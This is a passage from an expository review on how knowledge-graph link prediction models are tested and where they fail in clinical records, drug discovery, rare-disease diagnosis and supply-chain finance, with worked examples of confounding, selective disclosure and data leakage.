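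A user can catch such cases by comparing the two scores before acting on either. TxGNN's graph has 30,675 contraindications and 9,388 treatments, enough to train both. A more direct test of any model would be to count the known contraindications among its top treatment suggestions.

### What happened to the predictions?

Even a well-designed test on recorded facts can't establish that a new prediction is right. The follow-up described below compares predictions with prescriptions, publications and existing trials. It includes no laboratory experiments and no trials started because of a model's prediction.

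In the most systematic comparison, Huang and colleagues examined 478 diseases and 1,290 drugs in the records of 1.27 million adults in the Mount Sinai health system in New York. For each disease and drug, they calculated the log of the ratio between the odds that patients with the disease received the drug and the odds for patients with other diseases. They used TxGNN to rank drugs for each disease, excluding drugs already linked to it in the graph. The top candidates had an average log odds ratio of 2.26, compared with about 1.09 for the bottom half of the list and 2.92 for approved treatments.

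Doctors therefore often prescribe the drugs that TxGNN suggests, but this doesn't show that they work. Smokers are more likely than other people to be depressed, so antidepressants would appear often in the records of people with nicotine dependence even if they helped no one quit. Contraindicated pairs were not unusually common, which makes side effects an unlikely explanation for the result, but Huang and colleagues accept that other confounding factors may remain. Existing prescriptions also can't confirm a use that no doctor has tried yet.

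Individual cases are easier to understand but also easier to cherry-pick. Huang and colleagues describe three rare diseases for which they looked for supporting evidence after seeing TxGNN's prediction. For Kleefstra syndrome, which affects brain development, TxGNN's first choice was the sleeping pill zolpidem. Zolpidem has temporarily improved speech and alertness in some people with severe brain injuries, although a sleeping pill seems an odd choice for an underactive brain. For Wilson's disease, TxGNN ranked deferasirox first. The cited evidence is that the drug removes iron from the liver, but Wilson's disease is a build-up of copper. With thousands of drugs and a large literature, a determined reader can find some support for many drug-disease pairs.

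Abo-Dahab and colleagues checked the top predictions of their largest GNN and counted 6 of the first 14 as confirmed. But US regulators had approved one of the six, dabigatran for blood clots in the lungs, in 2014. The training data ran to 2022, so the model filled a gap in the database rather than predicting a discovery. Others, such as pantoprazole for stomach ulcers, are standard practice. The researchers' most novel example, etrasimod for the skin disease atopic dermatitis, ranked 22nd. In a Phase II trial, etrasimod missed its main goal but did better than placebo on another measure.

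This example also exposes a problem with the false triples. A use of an approved drug counted as false if that use had reached a trial but not approval, which is more realistic than choosing random pairs. But a promising trial still in progress looks the same in the database as one that failed. Etrasimod for atopic dermatitis would itself count as false under this rule if ChEMBL had recorded the trial.

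Hu and colleagues had medical experts review BioPathNet's suggestions for Alzheimer's disease and acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, and also compared the suggestions with clinical trials. Such reviews can remove bad candidates cheaply, especially if each prediction comes with an explanation. In a small study of TxGNN, 12 clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct. Seeing the paths behind a prediction improved their accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49%. However, the answers were already known, and judging such predictions is easier than judging a new idea.

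A stronger follow-up would fix the list of candidates before anyone looked for evidence, then test them all in the same way. It would also need a comparison group, such as drugs that doctors or a simple baseline would have chosen for the same disease. If 3 of a model's 20 candidates worked in the laboratory, but 3 of 20 comparison drugs did too, the result would not show that the model's candidates were better.

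## Which failures matter with clinical records?

Huang and colleagues used hospital records to check a model's drug suggestions. Other researchers build the graph from such records, or use a graph to interpret one patient's symptoms. The most harmful failures are probably omissions, such as a dangerous drug combination missing from a warning list, because nothing prompts a clinician to check for it. False links can also look convincing, because the errors in patient records are not random.

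### How records distort a graph

To build a graph from records, a program searches diagnosis codes and free-text notes for diseases, symptoms and drugs, and maps each mention to a standard name. Researchers then measure how strongly each disease is associated with each symptom. A strong association becomes a triple such as (appendicitis, causes, nausea).

A patient's record may well omit a disease the patient has. A doctor treating a broken wrist may not mention the patient's eczema, and a hospital that assigns codes mainly for billing has little reason to add it. The gaps therefore depend on why the patient came, unlike the random deletions in the experiments described earlier.

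Sicker patients also have more entries in their records. In *Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs*, Chen, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) found a median of 17 diseases and 37 symptoms in the complete records of patients aged 65 to 84, compared with 2 and 7 for patients under 21. A record with 17 diseases and 37 symptoms contains 629 disease–symptom pairs, most of them coincidental, compared with 14 pairs in a record with 2 diseases and 7 symptoms.

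Age can therefore create a false link. Suppose a hospital has these patients:

| Patients | Number | With shingles | With bone loss | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| Younger | 4,000 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| All | 5,000 | 140 | 400 | 31 |

Bone loss affects 30% of the older patients and 2.5% of the younger ones, whether or not they have shingles. But across the whole hospital, 31 of the 140 patients with shingles have bone loss (22%), compared with 369 of the other 4,860 (7.6%). Shingles seems to triple the risk only because most patients who have it are older.

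### A graph from 273,174 emergency visits

This error occurred in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* (Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), which built a graph of 156 diseases and 491 symptoms from visits to a Boston emergency department. The study compared three ways of scoring a link. Naive Bayes divides a symptom's frequency with the disease by its frequency without it and takes the logarithm, which gives ln(22.1/7.6) = 1.07 in the example. Logistic regression predicts the disease from all the symptoms and uses each symptom's weight as its score. Both methods wrongly proposed bone loss as a symptom of shingles.

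The third method, noisy OR, makes diseases compete to explain a symptom. It gives the probability of a symptom as

1 − (1 − l) × Π f,

where l is the chance that the symptom appears without any of the listed diseases, and the product runs over the patient's diseases, each of which fails to cause the symptom with probability f. The score of a link is 1 − f. Suppose l is 0.01 and the model blames shingles for bone loss with f = 0.78. It then predicts bone loss in 1 − 0.99 × 0.78 = 23% of patients who have shingles but not osteoporosis. If the records show almost none in that group, training raises f towards 1 and the false link disappears.

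This works only if the records mention the osteoporosis. Otherwise the model again attributes some of the effect of osteoporosis to shingles. The published noisy OR graph still lists bone loss as a symptom of retinal detachment, with a score of 0.015, presumably because both are more common in old age. A cut-off high enough to remove that link would also remove "seeing spots", a real warning sign of retinal detachment that scores only 0.009.

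Rotmensch and colleagues compared their links with a health graph that Google had compiled with physicians' help. At the cut-off where noisy OR found half of Google's links, only 23% of the links it proposed were in Google's graph. When a physician judged the links instead, 87% were correct at 50% recall. Many of the apparent errors were therefore true facts that Google didn't list, as with the unlisted Olympic sports described earlier. However, the physician's test was lenient, because it accepted a link if the disease "rarely" causes the symptom and measured recall only against links that Google or one of the two best models had suggested.

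### Which diseases and patients does the graph get wrong?

Chen and colleagues compared the 50 diseases that the same noisy OR model handled best with the 50 it handled worst. In the worst group, 32% of the diseases had patients with unusually many other diseases, compared with 18% in the best group. The model did very badly on obesity, perhaps because patients with obesity had 4.3 recorded diseases on average, which makes it hard to tell which disease causes which symptom. Having few recorded cases made no difference, but every disease had at least 100 mentions.

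They also built a separate graph for each age group. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.310 for patients aged 45 to 64, 0.197 for those under 21 and 0.165 for those aged 85 or over. Small samples probably explain part of the gap, since the youngest and oldest groups each had fewer than 18,000 visits, compared with about 91,000 for the middle group. But the oldest group had more visits than the youngest and still scored lower. Google's graph may also be a poor standard for very old patients, because it has one list of symptoms per disease for all ages. Adding the patients' age and sex to the noisy OR model didn't help (0.339 with them, 0.340 without).

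Chen and colleagues then repeated the work with 7.4 million notes from other parts of the same hospital system, covering almost all of the same patients. They treated each note as a separate case, grouped notes written at most 30 days apart into episodes, or combined everything about a patient.

| Method | Emergency visits | Single notes | Episodes | Whole histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy OR | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.318 |
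| Naive Bayes | 0.252 | 0.227 | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Logistic regression | 0.193 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Noisy OR still ranked first, but logistic regression overtook naive Bayes even though the patients had hardly changed. Noisy OR also did not improve with 27 times as many records. One reason may be that emergency staff ask about all current symptoms, while most other notes have a narrower purpose. The reference standard also favours the emergency data, because Rotmensch and colleagues chose diseases and symptoms that were common enough in those data.

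### Warnings about new drugs

A doctor who prescribes a new drug needs to know which other drugs it might interact with. In *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction*, Celebi, Uyar and colleagues (2019) tested whether embeddings can predict these interactions. They removed all interactions from a graph built from the DrugBank database, computed a vector for each drug, and trained a classifier on pairs of vectors. The data had 253,449 known interactions among 2,124 drugs, plus an equal number of other pairs, chosen at random, as negatives.

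The table gives the AUC for one of their embedding methods, RDF2Vec, which learns vectors from random walks through the graph. A "new" drug has no interactions in the training data. For the last column, the classifiers were trained on a 2015 version of DrugBank and predicted the interactions added by 2018.

| Classifier | Random pairs | One drug new | Both drugs new | Later interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
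| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, does much better than logistic regression on random pairs but no better when both drugs are new. It probably learned how often each drug interacts. That helps against random negatives, as in the gene-pair tests described earlier, but not with a drug that has no recorded interactions.

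The scores on new drugs are still well above guessing, so the vectors contain some pharmacological information. But the classifiers predicted only whether two drugs interact, not how severe the interaction is. Three of 86 types of interaction account for 60% of the cases with a known type, so the average is a poor measure of performance on rare types, some of which may be dangerous.

### Diagnosing rare diseases

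SHEPHERD, a GNN described in Zitnik Lab's *Few shot learning for rare disease diagnosis* (2025), ranks the genes that might explain a patient's symptoms. *PhenoKG* (2025) explains that SHEPHERD first learns link prediction on a medical graph and then learns to rank genes. It combines the vectors of a patient's symptoms into one vector and looks for genes whose vectors are close to it. Because few real patients share a rare disease, its developers trained it mostly on simulated patients, using more than 40,000 of them.

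SHEPHERD was tested on 465 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose doctors could not find a diagnosis. It ranked the responsible gene first for 40% of them when it chose from lists that experts had narrowed to about 13 genes. With automatically filtered lists of about 244 genes, it did so for 21%. Guessing common genes doesn't explain these results, because 79% of the genes occurred in only one patient.

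The lists require genetic sequencing, which many hospitals lack. Cara, Zaripova and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Sparsification for GNN-based Rare Disease Diagnosis*, therefore gave SHEPHERD only the symptoms and about 6,000 candidate genes. SHEPHERD ranked the right gene first for 10.3% of 146 patients from MyGene2, a website where families share their cases. These patients differ from those in the earlier test, so the longer list may not explain the whole drop.

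MyGene2 is also a poor test of diagnosis. PIEZO2 is the causal gene in 36 of the 146 cases, so a program that always predicted it would be right 25% of the time and easily beat SHEPHERD. The best method on this data, PhenoApt, ranked the right gene first for 41.8% of patients. Its MRR was 0.640 for patients with common genes and 0.093 for those with rare ones.

Cara and colleagues' model, RareNet, has a similar weakness with unfamiliar genes. It ranked the right gene first for 57% of simulated patients when cases were split randomly into training and test sets, but for only 27% when the genes responsible for the test cases had caused no disease in the training cases.

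Even a patient with a well-known disease can be hard to match to it in the graph. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* reports that patients often have many symptoms that its knowledge base doesn't list for their disease. Some older methods treat every such symptom as strong evidence against the right diagnosis. The paper's similarity measure instead adds up the evidence from matching symptoms.

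### Can records confirm a predicted side effect?

Patient records can also be used to test predictions made from another graph. In *Knowledge graph prediction of unknown adverse drug reactions*, Bean, Wu and colleagues (2017) did this with a graph of 524 drugs. For each side effect, their method finds features, such as a shared target, that are unusually common among the drugs known to cause it, then looks for other drugs with the same features. They then searched the records of a London mental health trust and counted a prediction as confirmed if a patient had the side effect within 30 days of a prescription for that drug and no other.

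Across ten side effects, the records confirmed 81 of 199 predictions, while drugs chosen at random would have given about 42. For six of the ten, the method beat at least 95% of random selections. However, a single report could count as confirmation, as it did for the antidepressant trimipramine and akathisia, a form of restlessness. The random selections also ignored how often doctors prescribed each drug. Almost any complaint will occur in at least one of the thousands of patients on a popular drug, so a model that favours popular drugs would do well in this test. Choosing random drugs with similar numbers of patients to the predicted ones would make the test fairer.

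Toonsi, Schofield and Hoehndorf (2025), in *Causal knowledge graph analysis identifies adverse drug effects*, tried to remove such distortions. They asked whether a drug helps explain why one disease often follows another. If Y is the later disease and M is use of the drug, the effect through the drug is the average of

Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

This is how much the risk of the second disease would change for people without the first disease if they took the drug as often as people with the first disease do. Suppose the first disease raises use of the drug from 10% to 60%, and the drug raises the risk of the second disease from 2% to 4%. The effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1 percentage point. The graph helps to choose which other diseases and drugs to adjust for.

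Toonsi and colleagues tested disease pairs in two sets of records, UK Biobank and MIMIC-IV, which covers intensive-care patients at a US hospital. In the larger of two collections of hypotheses, they found 30,724 harmful effects, and 75% of these matched side effects in existing databases. But about two thirds of the hypotheses they could test gave a significant result, harmful or protective. That seems too many for drug effects alone to explain, even though the disease pairs were chosen because they often occur together.

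Disease severity is one likely cause of false results, because sicker patients take more drugs and develop more complications. For example, eleven blood pressure drugs appeared to lead to kidney cancer in patients with kidney disorders, although high blood pressure and kidney failure themselves raise the risk of that cancer. The researchers had used the number of diseases and drugs per patient as a rough measure of severity, but they still attributed about 6% of the 900 unmatched results they checked by hand to disease progression.

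A high accuracy score can't rule out this problem. *Applying precision medicine principles to the management of multimorbidity* describes a GNN trained on 12 years of insurance claims that predicted side effects with an AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.631 for logistic regression. If the list of known side effects contains similar errors, a model can score well by reproducing them.

### Moving to another hospital

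Patterns learned in one hospital may not hold in another. In the shingles example, a clinic that treated only older patients would find no link to bone loss, because 30% of its patients have bone loss whether or not they have had shingles. Even a true link can lead to a wrong probability. Multiple sclerosis is rare in the population but appeared very often in Rotmensch and colleagues' emergency data. If a symptom is five times as common in people with the disease, it raises a prior probability of 1% to about 5%, but a prior of 0.1% to only 0.5%. A model calibrated on emergency data would therefore need to be recalibrated for a family doctor's practice.

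Inconsistent coding causes further errors. UK Biobank has its own identifiers for medicines, while MIMIC-IV stores their names as free text. Toonsi and colleagues matched both to a standard list using text comparison and a language model, and they acknowledge that some matches may be wrong. The level of detail also varies, so one hospital may record "type 2 diabetes" and another "type 2 diabetes without complications". In their graph, everyone with the specific diagnosis also counts as having the general one. The reverse isn't possible, so a hospital that uses only general codes provides no evidence about the subtypes. The researchers evaluated the two sets of records separately because they had so few testable hypotheses in common.

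SHEPHERD's accuracy did not differ significantly between the 12 clinical sites of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. This is encouraging, but all the sites belong to one programme and describe symptoms with the same vocabulary. The task would be harder at a hospital that had to extract symptoms from ordinary notes. Retraining on local data can help, but it may make the model worse at what it learned earlier, as happened with predictions about diseases in the experiment with two versions of PrimeKG.

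### What would a clinician notice?

A physician can quickly reject bone loss as a symptom of shingles. Rotmensch and colleagues estimate that, at a recall of 60%, physicians would have to discard fewer than two in ten of the links noisy OR suggests to leave only correct ones. But physicians who only check suggested links can't restore the ones the model never suggested. About a third of the symptoms in Google's graph were missing because the program found fewer than ten mentions of each. One was the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which staff had spelled in too many ways.

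An omission can be even harder to notice in a shortlist. RareNet narrows thousands of genes to a small set for each patient, and on MyGene2 that set lacked the right gene for 43% of patients. A doctor would see a list of plausible genes whether or not the right one was included. SHEPHERD's tests with expert lists can't reveal this failure, because those lists normally include the right gene.

Some false links are also too plausible to reject on sight. Toonsi and colleagues found that the cholesterol drug simvastatin might contribute to chronic lung disease, which nobody had reported. They adjusted for smoking, but people's answers about smoking don't accurately measure how much smoke they have inhaled. If the link is false, a warning could lead patients to stop taking a useful drug. A clinician can't settle the question from individual cases, since many people who take simvastatin would develop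 lung disease anyway.

It is also hard to notice when a model works poorly for patients over 85, because each wrong answer looks like an isolated mistake. A hospital could look for such failures by running the model on past patients with confirmed diagnoses. For each age group, it would measure how often the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list and how highly the model ranked it when it was there.

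## Which failures matter in financial analysis?

An investor who wants to know which manufacturers depend on a bankrupt chipmaker can rarely check a model's predictions, because companies keep most of their suppliers secret. The most serious failure is therefore missing a link between companies when no disclosure rule covers that link. Ordinary tests can't reveal this failure, because they only measure whether a model can recover recorded links that were hidden from it. False links also do harm, especially when a graph confuses two companies or contains facts that nobody knew at the time being analyzed.

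### Suppliers, owners and news

Manufacturers usually know the firms they buy from but not those firms' own suppliers. Given the query (?, supplies, brake maker), a model can rank likely suppliers whose failure might stop production. Insurers care about the answer too, and Aviva sponsored work on such models at Cambridge, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Predicting Hidden Supply Network Dependencies*. Analysts also use graphs to trace who owns a company and to connect companies with events in the news.

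The evidence on ownership is very thin. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) lists many financial uses of graphs, from fraud detection to measuring systemic risk, but not predicting missing owners. The closest test is in a 2023 review by Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, *Reconstructing supply networks*, which describes a classifier that sorts news sentences into supply links, ownership links and neither. The classifier, which can find only owners named in the news, had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.38 for guessing, and a later version reached 0.81.

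A missing ownership link can hide the connection between two loans. If A owns 60% of B and B owns 50% of C, A indirectly owns 30% of C. Without the link between A and B, C seems unrelated to A, and a bank that lent to both A and C would treat the loans as independent risks. People who hide behind shell companies also choose which links go missing, so known owners may not help much in predicting hidden ones.

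### Which supply links go unrecorded?

US accounting rules require listed companies to report customers that provide at least 10% of their revenue. *Firm-level production networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the commercial database Compustat relies entirely on these reports. FactSet and Bloomberg add information from websites and press releases, but listed companies are still overrepresented in their data.

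A company can have at most ten customers that each provide 10% of its revenue, however many it sells to. The rule also doesn't measure how much a buyer depends on a supplier, which is what a buyer worried about its supplies needs to know. A chipmaker that gets 1% of its revenue from a carmaker doesn't have to name the carmaker, even if the carmaker can't build a car without those chips.

Other countries have different gaps. Japanese credit agencies ask firms to list no more than 24 or 60 of their suppliers and customers, depending on the agency. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) notes that disclosure in China typically covers only the major partners of listed firms. Some firms also have a reason to keep their suppliers secret. *Predicting Hidden Links in Supply Networks* (Brintrup, Wichmann and colleagues, 2018) points out that a buyer who learns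 where its supplier gets its parts could negotiate with that source directly and squeeze the supplier's margin.

Tax records show how many supplier links are missing from other datasets. Bacilieri and colleagues studied records from Ecuador and Hungary that should include every sale between domestic firms. The average firm had about 40 suppliers, compared with fewer than three in the sparsest datasets they reviewed. Some financial studies use even sparser graphs. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) predicts share returns from a graph with 51 links among 48 large US companies, about one per company.

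Incomplete records can also reverse a pattern. In the tax data, more firms have very large numbers of customers than very large numbers of suppliers, but in FactSet the reverse is true. The 10% rule may explain this, because it limits how many customers a seller must report but not how many sellers can report the same large buyer. A model trained on FactSet could therefore underrate firms with very many customers.

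### A test that misses the small suppliers

Suppose 200 firms supply a carmaker. Half are large and listed, and half are small and unlisted. The database records most of the large firms but few of the small ones.

| | Large, listed | Small, unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Actual suppliers | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded | 80 | 5 |
| Missing | 20 | 95 |
| Share a model can find | 90% | 10% |

A researcher who tests the model on a random sample of recorded links will mostly test it on large firms. On average, the model will find (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5)/85 = 85% of the sampled links, but only (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 95)/115 = 24% of the links that are really missing. Randomly deleting triples, as in the earlier damage experiments, would not expose the problem, because it would remove about the same share of recorded links from both groups.

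The weakness comes partly from the training data. If 10% of both large and small firms are suppliers, but the database lists 8% of the large firms and only 0.5% of the small ones as suppliers, a model that fits the database perfectly will rank small firms too low.

Correcting this requires an estimate of how many suppliers are missing. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web--Knowledge--Web Pipeline* (2026) borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One of them, Chao1, estimates the number missing as

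f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number of suppliers found once and f₂ the number found twice. If a search finds 40 suppliers once and 20 twice, about 1,600/40 = 40 more remain. The estimate will be too low if some suppliers never appear on the web at all, and it doesn't identify the missing ones.

### How well do models find supply links?

Many link prediction methods assume that similar entities are connected. This works badly for suppliers, because two makers of car seats are more likely to compete than to trade. Brintrup and colleagues instead used associations between products. If seat makers often buy from fabric makers, a fabric maker is a plausible supplier for another seat maker. On the supply networks of Saab, Volvo and Jaguar Land Rover, their method had an AUC of about 0.8. Its two most useful features were these product associations and the number of links a firm already had. The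 second feature puts firms with few recorded links at a disadvantage.

Kosasih and Brintrup then used a GNN in *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain*. Like GraIL, it scores a pair of firms from the part of the graph around them. According to Mungo and colleagues' review, the GNN reached an AUC of about 0.95 on an automotive network. If that figure held for a buyer choosing among 170,000 firms, the average missing supplier would rank about 8,500th, far too low for a usable shortlist.

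Leaving most unlinked pairs out of a test makes link prediction look easier, as it does for drugs and diseases. One study in the review reports an F1 of 0.85 on 34,000 linked and 34,000 unlinked pairs of Japanese manufacturers, but its 30,000 firms form about 900 million possible supplier–customer pairs.

Supply chain graphs extracted from text also contain doubtful links. Brockmann and colleagues' *Supply Chain Link Prediction on an Uncertain Knowledge Graph* (2022) combines links extracted from the web with a GNN that models their uncertainty and gives its predictions confidence scores. It reports a 60% improvement over earlier methods, but the dataset is new and the paper is labelled as work in progress. Users also can't work out from a relative gain how many of the confident predictions are true.

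A simple baseline may do as well as a complex model. Santucci, Cimini and Squartini (2026), in *Missing links prediction*, hid 10% to 50% of the links in networks of world trade and interbank deposits, at random and ten times over. Models based on nodes' degrees were about as accurate as gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. The simplest of these models estimates the chance of a link as

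kᵢkⱼ / 2L,

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the two degrees and L is the number of links. With degrees of 20 and 10 in a network of 500 links, the chance is 200/1,000 = 20%. Selective disclosure would distort this estimate badly. If the records show only 4 of a firm's 40 partners, its estimated chance of any further link falls to about a tenth of what it should be.

### Other countries, industries and years

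*Reconstructing production networks using machine learning* (Mungo, Lafond et al., 2023) tested whether gradient boosting can predict supply links where no network data exist, using each firm's industry, location and size. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95 when training and test links came from the same dataset (Compustat, FactSet or Ecuador's tax records). It stayed above 0.75 when the model was trained on some countries in a dataset and tested on another, such as Japan. Training on FactSet and testing on Ecuador's records, or the reverse, reduced performance much further, though it remained better than guessing.

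The last test changes both the country and the way the data were collected. Bacilieri and colleagues found that reporting thresholds cause larger differences between datasets than countries do, so the switch from disclosed links to tax records may explain much of the drop. Training on Hungary's complete records and testing on Ecuador's would help separate the two causes.

European statisticians are preparing a similar experiment. In *Report describing the training and test sets*, Quaresma, Cunha and colleagues (2025) built a network from Portuguese electronic invoices, which now exceed 100 million a month, to train models for other countries. They know only the municipality of each firm's headquarters, so when a Lisbon-based firm sells from a factory in Porto, the sale can appear to come from Lisbon. This could make distance a weaker predictor. The report describes the data but gives no accuracy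 results for a finished model.

Results from the car industry may not carry over to other industries. Bacilieri and colleagues cite an automotive network in which firms with extremely many suppliers are more common than firms with extremely many customers, the opposite of the pattern in tax records.

Tests across years are rare. Sasaki and Sakata, whose work the review describes, used a 2010 network of 130,000 Japanese firms to predict links that first appeared in 2011. They report an F1 of 0.80 with one unlinked pair for every true link. However, a link that is new to a database may be years old. Hungary originally required firms to report only sales above about $10,000, then lowered the threshold and abolished it in 2020. Many small suppliers that seem to appear in 2021 were probably there already. Recording problems had the opposite effect in FactSet, reducing its number of links in 2022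 and 2023. A model could mistake these missing records for ended contracts.

Newer systems mostly try to collect more evidence. Fukada and Mizuno extract links in China from the short summaries in search results. *Helicase* (2026) uses language-model agents that search where the graph is uncertain. *An Analytics-Driven Approach to Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng and Brintrup, 2025) uses federated learning, which lets organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. These methods may find firms that disclosure rules miss, but measuring how many are still missing requires complete records.

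### A graph drawn from the news

*FinDKG* (Li and Sanna Passino, 2024) presents a financial graph built from about 400,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 1999 and 2023. Li and Sanna Passino trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on triples that GPT-4 had extracted from 5,000 financial news articles. They then used Mistral 7B to extract triples such as (Covid-19, negative impact on, tourism sector) from the full *Journal* collection, and dated each triple by its article. None of the graph's 15 relations means "supplies", so the graph can link a company to a crisis but can't show which companies will run short of parts.

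The task is to predict later triples from earlier ones. Li and Sanna Passino's GNN uses entity types, such as company or product, and outperformed earlier models. They also report that a portfolio chosen with its help beat existing funds that invest in AI. Neither result establishes that the model predicts real events well. The same language model extracted the training and test triples, so a link prediction model can score better by reproducing the language model's repeated mistakes. The portfolio test covered only one investment theme, which isn't enough to tell skill from luck.

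### Companies with the same name

News articles may call both Delta Air Lines and Delta Electronics "Delta". FinDKG matches names with Sentence-BERT, which turns text into vectors and compares them. But similar names can belong to different companies, and a subsidiary's name may look nothing like its parent's.

Suppose a graph merges two companies called "Delta" that each have five suppliers and five customers. The graph contains 10 × 10 = 100 routes from a supplier through the merged company to a customer, and half of them are false. Checking each triple against its article might not reveal the error, because each article correctly reports that "Delta" buys from or sells to someone.

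The opposite mistake gives one company two identities. It can leak test answers, as duplicate drug identifiers did in DRKG, and hide a concentration of risk. If half of a manufacturer's parts come from one company under two names, the manufacturer seems to have a backup supplier.

Corporate mergers change which links are correct over time. If company A buys company B in 2021 and a database moves all of B's old links to A, the graph for 2019 will show A selling to customers it didn't yet have. Keeping A and B as separate entities and adding a dated ownership triple avoids this.

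### Facts from after the prediction date

Rewriting past records after a merger also gives a model information from the future, and using company reports can do the same. A report on 2022 usually appears in 2023, so a test that predicts share prices for June 2022 shouldn't use the customers named in that report. A graph needs two dates for each fact, one for when it was true and one for when it became public. *Modal-adaptive Knowledge-enhanced Graph-based Financial Prediction from Monetary Policy Conference Calls with LLM* (2024), which uses FinDKG, notes that later information can influence a prediction.

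FinDKG's dataset page provides training and test sets in chronological order, which prevents the most obvious leak of future information into training. But the language model that extracted the triples was trained on text written after many of the articles, so when it processes an article from 2005, it could add information that became known only later.

Asking a language model to predict links directly carries a greater risk. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model the names, descriptions and known partners of two companies and asks whether the first supplies the second. A model trained on text about a contract between them can answer from memory. Replacing the names with invented ones would help measure this, although a detailed description could still identify a well-known company.

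### What one missing link does to a loss estimate

Suppose a carmaker earns $100 million a month. Cars with parts from supplier A bring in $30 million, cars with parts from B $50 million, and cars with parts from C $20 million. A chipmaker that supplies A and B, but not C, goes bankrupt, and replacing its chips takes a month.

| Links from the chipmaker in the graph | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
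| A and B (correct) | $80 million |
| A only | $30 million |
| A, B and C | $100 million |
| A and C | $50 million |

Missing the link to B hides more than half of the loss. The false link to C could lead the carmaker to stockpile parts it doesn't need. In the last row, the two errors partly cancel in the total, but the carmaker would prepare for a shortage at the wrong supplier.

Probabilities don't fully solve the problem. If the graph contains the link to A and a model gives the link to B a probability of 40%, the expected loss is $30 million + 0.4 × $50 million = $50 million, but the actual loss will be either $30 million or $80 million. An insurer with many unrelated clients can use such averages if the probabilities are calibrated. But if B supplies all of those clients, one missing link makes every estimate too low. The carmaker would do better to ask B where it buys its chips, although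 B may not want to answer.

The Economic Systemic Risk Index measures how much an economy's total output falls when one firm disappears and the disruption spreads to its suppliers and customers. Mungo and colleagues' review suggests that estimating the index may require only a subset of key links, so a model's average accuracy over all links could be a poor guide to how well it estimates the index. In *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*, Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2026) aim to reproduce this kind of risk from industry totals. A central bank might use the inferred network even if many individual links are wrong, but the carmaker needs to know about the link to B. Most published tests report only AUC or F1, and there is little evidence that predicted links have improved a loss estimate for a real bankruptcy.
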